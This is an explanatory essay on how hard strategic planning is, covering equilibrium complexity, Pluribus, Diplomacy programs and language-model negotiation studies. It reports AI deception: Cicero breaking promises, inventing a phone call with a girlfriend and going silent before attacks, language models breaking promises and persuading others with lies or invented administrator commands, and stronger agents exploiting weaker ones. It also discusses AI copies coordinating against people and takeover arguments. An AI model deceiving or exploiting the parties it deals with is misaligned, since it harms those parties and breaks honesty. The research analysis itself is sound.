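*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that finding an equilibrium cannot be NP-complete, because NP contains only yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. However, Conitzer notes that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which the players' payoffs add up to more than a given amount. Two parties who want an equilibrium that is good for them jointly therefore face an NP-hard problem.

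Finding an approximate equilibrium is only a little easier than finding an exact one. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the problem stays PPAD-complete if the permitted error has to shrink as the game grows. If the error can stay fixed, a known method takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

Zero-sum games lose their computational advantage when there is a third player. Suppose a bystander joins the firm and the union, has no moves, and loses whatever the other two gain in total. The three payoffs add up to zero, but the firm and the union face the same choices as before. A fast method for solving three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve every two-player general-sum game.

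Equilibria are hard to compute even with only two opposing sides, if each side has several players. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete, even though teammates share a payoff and one team's gain is the other's loss. The problem is hard because teammates choose separately. If one side has a single player, the problem belongs to a smaller class inside PPAD.

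### Working out a commitment

Commitment can make the planner's calculation easier. Conitzer gives the payoffs for a game that could describe a supplier (listed first) and a customer.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Cut corners | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Work carefully | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The supplier earns 1 more by cutting corners whatever the customer does. The customer knows this, so it places a small order and each gets 1. If the supplier could commit to working carefully, the customer would place a large order and the supplier would get 2. The supplier does even better by committing to work carefully on just over half its jobs, chosen at random. The customer still prefers the large order, and the supplier gets almost 2.5 while the customer gets about 0.5.

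To find the best commitment, the supplier solves one linear program for each of the customer's moves. Each program gives the most the supplier can earn with a strategy that makes that move the customer's best reply. The supplier then chooses the strategy that earns the most, so the problem is in P. Once the supplier has bound itself, its own strategy no longer needs to be a best response, which removes the circularity. A planner able to bind itself therefore has an easier problem than one looking for an equilibrium, but only in games that fit in a payoff table. Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games played over several moves.

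### Settlements with many issues or many parties

Finding a fair settlement is easy if the parties can adjust its terms smoothly. Suppose a firm and a union are negotiating pay and hours, and any mixture of two possible contracts is also possible. The Nash product then has a single peak, so a planner can start from any contract that both sides prefer to a strike and keep making changes that raise the product without getting stuck at a second-best deal.

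Yes-or-no clauses that affect each other are much harder. Suppose a firm with 30 plants has to put each one on an early or a late shift, and certain pairs of plants can share drivers if their shifts differ. There are about a billion possible schedules. Finding the one with the largest saving is NP-hard in general, even if the firm and the union are honest with each other and have agreed to split the saving equally. So bargainers can miss a better deal simply because it is hard to find. But a schedule that is nearly as good may be easy to find and would still leave both sides better off.

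When several parties bargain, some may do better by leaving and making their own deal. Ten parties can form 1,023 groups, and twenty can form more than a million. A settlement is stable only if none of these groups would gain by leaving, and in general nobody knows a fast way even to check this.

A mediator faces similar limits when choosing a joint plan that every party would rather commit to than ignore. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) shows that with two parties and no chance events, a mediator can find the plan with the largest total payoff in polynomial time. With chance events the problem becomes NP-hard, and with three or more parties the same method includes an NP-hard step.

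Keeping an agreement also gets harder with a third party. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) recounts that an equilibrium of a repeated game can be found in polynomial time with two players, but that with three the problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game. Two players can each work out how to punish the other, but with three, two may have to act together to punish the one who broke the deal.

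### Exploiting an opponent who looks a few moves ahead

A planner that exploits its opponent instead of looking for an equilibrium can face hard problems too. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, analyse an opponent who chooses as follows:

1. She has a fixed way of scoring positions, which may be accurate or not.
2. On her turn, she looks a set number of moves ahead, knowing the planner's strategy.
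3. She takes the move that leads to the highest average score at that depth, assuming that she plays well in between.
4. On her next turn she looks ahead again, sees further into the game and may change her mind.

The planner knows how its opponent scores positions and commits to a strategy before play begins. The planner's calculation is in P if the opponent looks one move ahead, always knows where she is in the game, and breaks ties by a fixed rule or against the planner. Her choice then depends only on her scores for the positions one move away, so the planner's intended later moves can't affect it. The planner can therefore work out her possible moves in advance and plan around them.

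An opponent who looks two moves ahead takes the planner's next move into account, so the planner's commitment changes what she does. Kroer and Sandholm prove that finding the best commitment is then NP-hard, by building a logic puzzle into a game that could describe an election.

A candidate must take a yes-or-no position on each of 50 issues, and can't tell different voters different things. Each group of voters cares about three of the issues and wants a particular answer on each. A group can stay at home, which is worth 2/3 to the group and 0 to the candidate, or support the candidate because of one of its three issues. Support is worth 1 to the candidate, and 1 to the group if the candidate takes the position it wanted on that issue and 0 if not. The candidate can't win over both sides of an issue by being vague, because each group needs at least a 2/3 chance of getting its answer. To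 win every group, the 50 positions must give each group at least one of its three answers. Deciding whether such a set of positions exists is NP-complete, and with 50 issues there are about 10^15 sets to try.

But this difficulty would protect the voters very little. If the candidate chose every position by tossing a coin, a group would stay at home only if all three answers went against it, which happens one time in eight. The candidate would win 7/8 of the groups on average, and needs only a majority. The hard part is doing better than 7/8. Kroer and Sandholm cite a proof that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best possible result in puzzles of this kind.

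The planner's problem is also NP-hard against an opponent who looks only one move ahead if hidden information keeps her from telling six or more positions apart. The same is true if she breaks ties in the planner's favour, because the planner must then find a strategy that makes the best use of every tie at once.

Kroer and Sandholm tested their method on Kuhn's three-card poker and on a larger game with two kings and two jacks. Their opponent first scored every position at its equilibrium value, and they then added random errors to her scores. In Kuhn's game, an opponent with perfect scores could still be exploited if she looked one move ahead, but got the full value of the game if she looked two moves ahead. As the errors grew, the planner won more against both. In the larger game, looking two moves ahead was much better than looking one move ahead when the errors were small, but about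 the same when they were large. Looking further ahead therefore helps a person little if she misjudges the positions she sees. Even with perfect scores, it does not always help, as Kroer and Sandholm show with a counterexample.

Computing time rose quickly with the size of the game. Kuhn's game, which has 55 positions, took less than 0.2 seconds, and the larger one, with 199, usually took less than two seconds. On Leduc hold'em, which has 1,935 positions, the program had not finished after two hours.

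The planner also has to know how its opponent scores positions, and if it gets this wrong, the opponent may be able to exploit the mistake. Kroer and Sandholm think this is less of a danger against several short-sighted opponents, because they might have to coordinate to exploit it.

### Defenders who cannot compare notes

Coordination can matter more than skill. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one of them differs from the other two, that player loses 2 and the others win 1 each. If all three match, nobody wins or loses anything. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and each then averages 0. But if two of them secretly share a list of coin tosses and follow it, they always match each other. The third player then differs from them half the time and loses 1 a round on average, whatever strategy that player uses.

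Two people with such a list could beat a far cleverer planner. Without one, they must choose their moves separately, and Anagnostides and colleagues note that finding a team's best separate strategies against a single opponent is NP-hard. With the list, they can act as one player, and a linear program can solve the game if it is given as a payoff table. Agreeing in advance therefore makes the defenders stronger and their strategy easier to compute.

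In longer games, each defender sees things that the others do not. A bank might see a company's loans while a regulator sees its purchases, and neither the loans nor the purchases might look suspicious alone. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied teammates who share a goal and can plan together beforehand, but then act on different information without talking. They proved that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents.

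The proof uses a wall of square tiles, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Each of two teammates is given the position of a random square and names a tile for it. They lose if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that break the rules on neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other was given, so to be sure of winning they must agree on a tiling of the whole wall beforehand. A game of about 40 steps is long enough for a wall of more than a million squares, so the plan can be far longer than the description of the game.

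A single planner with incomplete information avoids much of this because it can sum up everything it has seen in one set of probabilities and plan from there. A teammate also has to consider what the others may have seen and what they think it has seen.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) shows that if teammates can report everything they see without penalty, planning for the team is no harder than planning for one agent. If their reports together reveal the whole situation, the problem is in P. But *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) found that when messages carry a penalty, such as the risk of revealing information to competitors, the worst case is as hard as it is without communication.

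Copies of one AI system would start with some of these advantages, since they could hold the same plan and the same list of random numbers. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) describes how a shared source of randomness lets agents coordinate without sending messages. In the heads-or-tails game, two copies could take 1 a round from a person in the third seat. But the teammates in the tile game also share a goal and a plan, and their problem is still NEXP-complete. To avoid this difficulty, the copies also have to share what they see. If they can do that instantly and without penalty, they face only a single planner's problem, whereas people have to hold meetings, may not trust each other, and often want different things.

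These theorems are about teams in general, and none of the four papers on teams discusses copies of an AI system. If the theorems do apply to copies, anyone who can block, delay or monitor the messages between them can bring back part of the difficulty of planning as a team. Defenders also gain from channels for sharing warnings quickly. They may not need an optimal plan, since a simple agreement, such as reporting every failed attempt to everyone, could be enough to stop a long plot.

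### Whether hardness keeps anyone safe

The complexity of politics may not keep people safe from being outmanoeuvred. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives some support to the view that politics is too complex for any system to master, arguing that if the existence of equilibria matters in debates about free markets, so does the difficulty of finding them. Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range forecasting lead to a similar conclusion without complexity theory.

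Hardness results are weak support for this conclusion because they describe how hard it is to find the best possible answer in the worst case. A planner only has to do better than its opponents, who also face hard problems. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that several methods for finding equilibria perform well in practice despite discouraging theoretical results.

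The clearest counterexample is Pluribus, which beat professional players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It had no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, since that guarantee holds only in two-player zero-sum games. Pluribus computed a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself, then searched a limited number of moves ahead during play. At the point where the search stopped, it assumed each player could choose among a few preset strategies for the rest of the hand.

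Kroer and Sandholm explain that these choices keep the program from overestimating how well it will do beyond the end of its search. A bluff might look better than it is if the program assumed that its opponents would keep playing as before, so it lets them switch to calling more often. In two-player zero-sum games, this method provably leads to an equilibrium as the number of ready-made strategies grows. No such proof exists for six players, but a handful of strategies was enough to win.

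Large numbers of people can also be easier to predict than one. Suppose a company plans to cut a benefit for 10,000 customers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of complaining. The company can't tell whether any particular customer will complain, but it can expect about 1,000 complaints and will seldom be wrong by more than 60. It doesn't need to search through the possible combinations of replies. A crowd is a much harder opponent when its members respond to each other. If the customers talk, a few early complaints might set off thousands more or might come to nothing, and the company's estimate could be badly wrong.

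Computational hardness counts against the assumption that a very intelligent system could find the best plan in any situation. Takeover arguments often assume a chance of success close to 1, and a planner with only approximate methods may be unable to establish that its chance is that high. A planner willing to gamble, however, doesn't need to establish this before acting.

### From poker to politics

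Kroer and Sandholm claim that games of imperfect information can describe auctions, negotiations, military conflict and cybersecurity. This is more modest than inferring that a program that beats everyone at a hard game could do the same in politics. Sandholm, who helped create Libratus and Pluribus, is also affiliated with companies named Strategy Robot and Strategic Machine, so he has an interest in such applications. Zewe goes further than Kroer and Sandholm and suggests that Ataraxos could be adapted to business negotiations.

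Pluribus's results may not carry over to politics. Like the other game-playing programs, Pluribus played under fixed rules and could practice without limit, whereas a politician's opponents can change the rules or bring in someone new. Poker and the games that Ataraxos plays also leave out negotiation.

The largest gap concerns opponents who can cooperate. Pluribus played poker against five opponents at a time, but the rules forbid them to work together against one player. In politics, the others usually join forces against somebody who is winning too much, as the two players with the shared list did. Pluribus's superhuman play is no evidence that a program could prevent this.

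## Diplomacy: programs that negotiate alliances in order to win

Unlike poker, the board game Diplomacy consists mostly of joining forces against rivals. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War, and a player who gains 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Each turn the players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once. A unit attacking a single defender fails on its own, because equal strength produces a standoff, but it can succeed with a neighbour's support, so players have to bargain for help. Promises are not binding, and players learn whether an ally kept its word only when the moves are revealed.

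Many games stop at a fixed date, and in one common scoring system each player's share of the score is proportional to the square of its number of supply centres. If five survivors hold 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the leader gets 52 per cent and the second player 23 per cent. Suppose these two are allies. Both have done better than an equal seven-way share of 14 per cent, but if the leader takes two centres from its ally, their shares become 65 and 12 per cent. A good player therefore has to reach agreements that others want and judge when breaking one will raise its score.

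### Cicero step by step

In 2022 a team at Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy by exchanging ordinary written messages with people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero learns from human games in advance, then repeats the other steps below as it sends and receives messages.

1. Learn from people. The team had 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, with 12.9 million messages. From these Cicero learned an anchor policy, which estimates how likely a person would be to make each move, given the board and the conversation so far.
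2. Predict the other players, by adjusting the anchor policy for what each of them stands to gain. The method is called piKL.
3. Choose its own move, the one with the best expected score against those predictions, less a small penalty for moves that a person would be unlikely to make after the same conversation.
4. Choose a move to ask the other player for. Cicero considers only moves that the player is reasonably likely to make, and picks the one that helps Cicero most.
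5. Write a message. A language model writes it to fit the two chosen moves, which the team calls the intent.
6. Filter the message. Cicero drops messages that make no sense, contradict its intended move or would bring a worse reply.

In piKL, each player *i* tries to maximise

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy (the probability it gives to each move), π_−i stands for the policies of the others, u_i is the player's expected score, and τ_i is its anchor policy. The term D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy strays from the anchor, and is zero when they match. The number λ sets how much straying counts. The solution is

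probability of a move ∝ τ(move) × e^(*Q*/λ)

where *Q* is the move's expected score. Ataraxos uses a rule of the same form, with its own earlier strategy in place of human play.

Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and people in England's position keep such a promise 80 per cent of the time and attack the other 20 per cent. Attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.05, on a scale where the seven scores add up to 1. piKL puts the probability of an attack at 29 per cent if λ is 0.1, and at 97 per cent if λ is 0.01. Cicero uses a range of values for λ to allow for both players who follow habit and players who follow their interests. Each player's best move depends on what the others do, so piKL repeats the calculation and averages the results until the predictions settle.

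The anchor matters because self-play alone can teach a program habits that its potential allies do not share. Bakhtin and colleagues report that, for this reason, a program trained only against itself did poorly in games with several people, although it was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without talk. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that, in Diplomacy without talk, search with a light anchor scored about 5 per cent higher than search without one and predicted human moves about 6 per cent better. A planner in Diplomacy therefore needs a good response model, because it cannot win without other players' help.

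### One prediction for alliance and attack

Cicero uses piKL's predictions to choose its moves, decide what to request and filter its messages. For the filter, it drafts eight messages, predicts how the recipient would move after reading each one, and calculates how valuable that move would be to Cicero. If the drafts differ enough in value, it drops the worst three.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. If England agrees and says it will leave the Channel, Cicero predicts that England will do so 85 per cent of the time, pulls back its own fleet as agreed and moves its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack about 90 per cent of the time, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees but asks France to abandon Kiel and Holland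 too, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

So Cicero uses the same method to cooperate with other players and to fight them. It predicts what the other player is likely to do, given the conversation and that player's interests, and then chooses whatever is best for its own score. It does not try to detect lies as such. An ally's gain counts only because it makes the ally more likely to go along, just as the selfish planner in the example with three deals considered B's gain only to get B's consent.

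### Tactics or talk

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, compared with 12.4 per cent for the others. Its average was 1.8 times an equal share, which is a fairer comparison because Cicero's gains lowered the others' average. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of players with more than one game and won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which suits a program that can write to six people at once.

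These results do not show whether Cicero won by negotiating or by moving its units well. To find out, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games, each with two to four people, who knew that a program was playing, and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, which is a strong result but less lopsided than it looks, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance.

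To measure persuasion, the team asked people to enter their planned moves before the talks, and recorded Cicero's plans. A parser turned the messages into moves. Player A counted as having persuaded player B if A suggested a move that B had not planned and B's final moves included it. A player counted as having broken a commitment if it announced a move and then did not make it.

| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
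|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more persuasive and more deceptive than Cicero, and that Cicero relies on tactics. The persuasion result is better supported than the deception result, though Cicero's design may explain part of it. Cicero proposes only moves that it already predicts are likely, so it has fewer chances to change other players' minds.

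The finding on deception is less certain. Only about half of the broken commitments that the detector flagged were real. Cicero also wrote almost twice as many messages per game as a person, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. Per game, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments and each person about 1.4. People suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of one another's, but they were poor judges, catching only five of the 45 lies that other people admitted telling them.

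In a separate test, Cicero played 180 games against itself, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. The three copies gained 0.2 more supply centres when they exchanged messages about moves than when they sent random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more. The test is weaker evidence about talking to people, because copies of one program can predict each other fairly well without talking.

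Among people, talk does seem to go with success. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used each tactic more tended to gain more supply centres that year, and eventual winners used more of them than losers with the same number of centres. The link is modest, since a program given only the tactics could tell who would gain centres 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Success may also lead to more talk, because a player whose plans are going well has more allies to write to.

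### A change of plan or a lie

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Cicero bases its messages on the move it intends to make. In part of its training, the team also left out the 5 per cent of turns that seemed most dishonest, meaning those most likely to draw a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The motive was partly strategic. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the team, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that every lie makes its victim less likely to trust the liar again.

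Park and colleagues reviewed Cicero's games and came to a very different conclusion. In one game Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany once England believed it. It also agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. After a server failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

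One defence is that Cicero had only changed its plan. It recalculates its move after every message, so a statement can be true when Cicero sends it and false two minutes later. This could explain the demilitarised zone case but not the North Sea case because, as Park and colleagues point out, Cicero had made its plan with Germany before it reassured England.

The published design suggests another explanation. Cicero bases its messages on an intent, which is a list of moves. The moves for the current turn come from its own plan, but those for later turns come from a model of what people would do, so a promise about next year never described Cicero's plan. An intent also cannot express a conditional promise such as "if somebody invades, I will defend you". Cicero's mention of a girlfriend probably came from imitation too. People in the training games often chatted about their lives, and the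 team blocked about 100 words and phrases to stop Cicero from inventing such details.

Whether a speaker lied or later changed plans matters much less to the listener than to someone judging the speaker. A player who hears "I will withdraw" may leave a border undefended, and loses just as much if the speaker meant it at the time. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore count an unannounced change of plan as deception.

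Cicero also had little reason to keep its word. The penalty for choosing a move that people would be unlikely to make is λ times the logarithm of the move's probability, and for Cicero's own moves λ is 0.003. If people would be nine times as likely to keep a certain promise as to break it, breaking it adds 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007, to the penalty, compared with an average player's score of 0.143. Any gain larger than 0.007 is enough to favor breaking the promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, which is how breaking a promise usually hurts the person who breaks it.

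Cicero also got around the honesty rule by staying silent. Zijlstra recalls that it often stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them, because its filters rejected honest messages that would give the plan away. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Players tended to accept the apology the first time and keep working with it.

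A program whose messages are honest can still mislead other players through its moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) introduced Meta's Diplodocus, which plays the version without talk and also plans with a form of piKL. Zijlstra recalls a game in which it moved into his territory, then repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer of alliance and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus attacked at once. The support misled him as a false promise would have, but this is one player's memory of one game, and it cannot show that the program was already planning the attack when it supported him.

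### Language models without special training

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without being trained on it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a weak model. The game score adds up years survived and supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The smallest models scored about 30. The test separates strong models from weak ones, but it can't rank the strong ones because the leaders' margins of error overlap.

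o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not talk, but by 0.65 when they could. The other players stayed friendlier to o3 than to Kimi-K2, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. With 20 games per model, the change in the gap could also be due to chance.

They then checked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another compared them with the next set of moves. The table gives the share of promises each model broke.

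| Model | Staying neutral | Defence and non-aggression | Joint attack | Supporting a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. Kimi-K2 made far more promises of joint attacks, which every model usually broke, but this explains little of the difference, because Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 per cent if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini.

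Duffy and colleagues call these broken promises betrayals, and think the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence would explain the last two columns equally well, because models rarely ordered support correctly and the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of all their orders. A model that promises support and then writes an invalid order has broken its promise by accident. Staying neutral takes no skill, so the first two columns are better evidence that models chose to break their promises. In those columns, Kimi-K2 broke its promises two to three times as often as Gemini.

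In another of their tests, lies worked better than arguments. The researchers set up a position in which every other power was Turkey's enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a given method in one round of talks. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved little. Lies worked 11 per cent of the time, and inventing an administrator's command that the recipient had to obey worked 31 per cent. Mistral-Small played all the recipients, so the result may reflect that model's gullibility more than the persuaders' skill.

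Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the instructions may matter as much as the model. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to play aggressively, warning it that a player who holds its position never wins, it won nine games in ten as France, up from three in ten. A developer could presumably also instruct a model to be a loyal ally, but the researchers did not test whether such a prompt would make it keep more of its promises.

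## What negotiation experiments with language models show

Diplomacy players divide a fixed total score, so anything two allies gain comes from other players. Parties negotiating a contract can also increase the total value they divide. Experiments in which language models negotiate contracts can therefore measure how much value the models create separately from how much each one claims, and test whether the two rise together as models improve.

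*GLEE* (2024) found that no single model did best on both efficiency and fairness against all the others in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Models have since become strong negotiators. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used cases from an MBA negotiation course and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did as well as trained business students or better. This result does not show whether the other party also gains.

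### When a stronger agent leaves the other side worse off

Suppose a contract could be worth up to 100 to two parties together, and neither gets anything if the talks fail. Two weak agents find a deal worth 70 and split it evenly, so each side gets 35. One side then switches to a stronger agent, and the deal is now worth 90. The other side gains from the switch only if it keeps more than 35/90, or about 39 per cent, of the total. With 45 per cent it gets 40.5, but with 30 per cent it gets 27, less than before, even though the deal is worth more in total.

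In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models to see which of these happens. The agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty, or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers varied the number of agents (up to ten), how much their interests conflicted, and how capable they were. They measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and by how much reasoning the model could do before replying.

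More capable models raised joint efficiency and also took more from weaker ones. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of today's leading models, so current systems already have this problem. The researchers conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee that nobody ends up worse off. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help them. Another version of the abstract for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that when interests conflicted strongly, results no longer rose steadily with capability.

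Calling an outcome exploitative requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton undergraduate thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution for the first two games. For the third it uses Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party's share of a project's cost depends on how much it values the project. In the example above, the Nash rule gives each side 45 of the 90, so an agent that took 63 would get 18 more than its fair share.

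The two accounts differ on treaties. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe treaty bargaining as the game whose outcomes were most stable when agents differed in capability, while the strongest signs of exploitation in the thesis came from treaties and item allocation. It is therefore doubtful that treaties protect weaker parties. The abstracts give the direction of these effects but not their size. Preliminary experiments in the thesis suggest that stronger agents keep their advantage in larger groups, and sometimes extend it by forming coalitions. This makes it seem less likely that weaker agents will join forces against a strong one.

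A smaller study, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), found that value creation and value claiming rose together, without this conflict. In its bargaining game, two players assign items without discussing them, and contested items lead to losses. The larger of two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss earned more than the smaller one, and the players' combined total was also higher, because the larger model clashed less often. More reasoning did not help here either.

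### Model family, patience and the split

Liang and Xu (2026) measure the size of both effects in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, a buyer who knows how much demand to expect negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who does not. They compare the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best response given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's moves.

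The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and, ignoring any cost of delay, captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus. The strongest tier captured 98.9 per cent and the weakest 91.0 per cent. Weak models were also much riskier to leave unsupervised, since 19.2 per cent of their negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one party, which never happened with the strongest tier.

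The models took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in equilibrium. Because of discounting, the delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible surplus. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test for settings where delay greatly reduces the surplus. Software that can exchange three offers in seconds might lose far less.

The split of the surplus depended more on which company made the model than on how capable the model was. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. When leading models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen's strongest model kept 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models.

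Within one family, the more capable model did take more. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent as buyer and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. This fits with the results of Zhang, Chen and colleagues if capability decides the split between unequal models and habits from training decide it between models of similar capability. Testing that would require both kinds of pairing in the same game.

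The instructions mattered more than either. The discount factors written into the prompts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the design could explain. This fits Rubinstein's model, in which the more patient side gets more. A firm can also give its agent a discount factor that differs from its own. An agent that believes it loses almost nothing by waiting will hold out for longer than the firm would, which works like Schelling's deposit. The best setting varied with the role and the model. Since changing one number in a prompt can make the same model bargain much harder, a large share is poor evidence that a model foresees its counterparty's responses well.

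### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether information about a counterparty helps the model that has it. Two copies of a model negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery time, warranty and colour. The researchers drew each side's preferences at random, then gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither. They ran 100 negotiations for each case. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3, and the team repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the Qwen3 results on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is a party's ideal contract.

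| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

An informed seller ended up with less, and the uninformed buyer with more. The buyer's gain is too large to be chance, but the seller's loss is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors.

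These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed deals count as 0, giving only the seller the information barely changes the buyer's average (from 0.57 to 0.56) and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. This makes the information look even worse, because it seems to have caused some deals to fail. However, the failure rates are noisy. In another experiment, the same pairing without the information failed 5 per cent of the time instead of 13.

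The models did understand each other. Their written reasoning correctly identified many of the other side's priorities early in the talks, and those with the list did so much better than those without. To see what went wrong afterwards, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one:

concession = sum, over the terms the agent mentions when reasoning about the other side, of the larger of 0 and *d* × Δ

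own gain = average, over the agent's most important terms, of *s* × Δ

Here Δ is the change in the offered value of a term, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number *d* is 1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of that term and −1 if it believes they want less. The number *s* is 1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

Suppose a seller's two most important terms are the price and the down payment. It believes the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts its price from 0.70 to 0.60, a concession of 0.10. If it asks for nothing in return, its own gain is (−0.10 + 0)/2 = −0.05. If it also raises the down payment from 0.30 to 0.60, its own gain is (−0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.10. A good negotiator should often score above zero on both concession and own gain.

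When the models made a concession, their own gain was usually near zero or negative, and it was lowest for the side that had the information. Some of this result comes from how gain was measured. Buyers always want a lower price and sellers a higher one, so any price cut by a seller that cares about price lowers its own gain. The measure also leaves out a favour that the other side returns two turns later.

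The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different versions of the car, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car or the interior got almost the same price as those who did not, differing by less than $1,000 on average. In the sedan deals, the final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price.

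Telling both sides to plan a trade before each offer, with something to give and something to ask for, did not help. Informed pairs failed to agree 20 per cent of the time with these plans and 13 per cent without, and their contracts came no closer to being efficient. The information itself did cut the contracts' average distance from an efficient one, from 0.084 to 0.053. So the models used their knowledge to create some value, but the informed side could not claim it.

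### Whether stronger models use what they know

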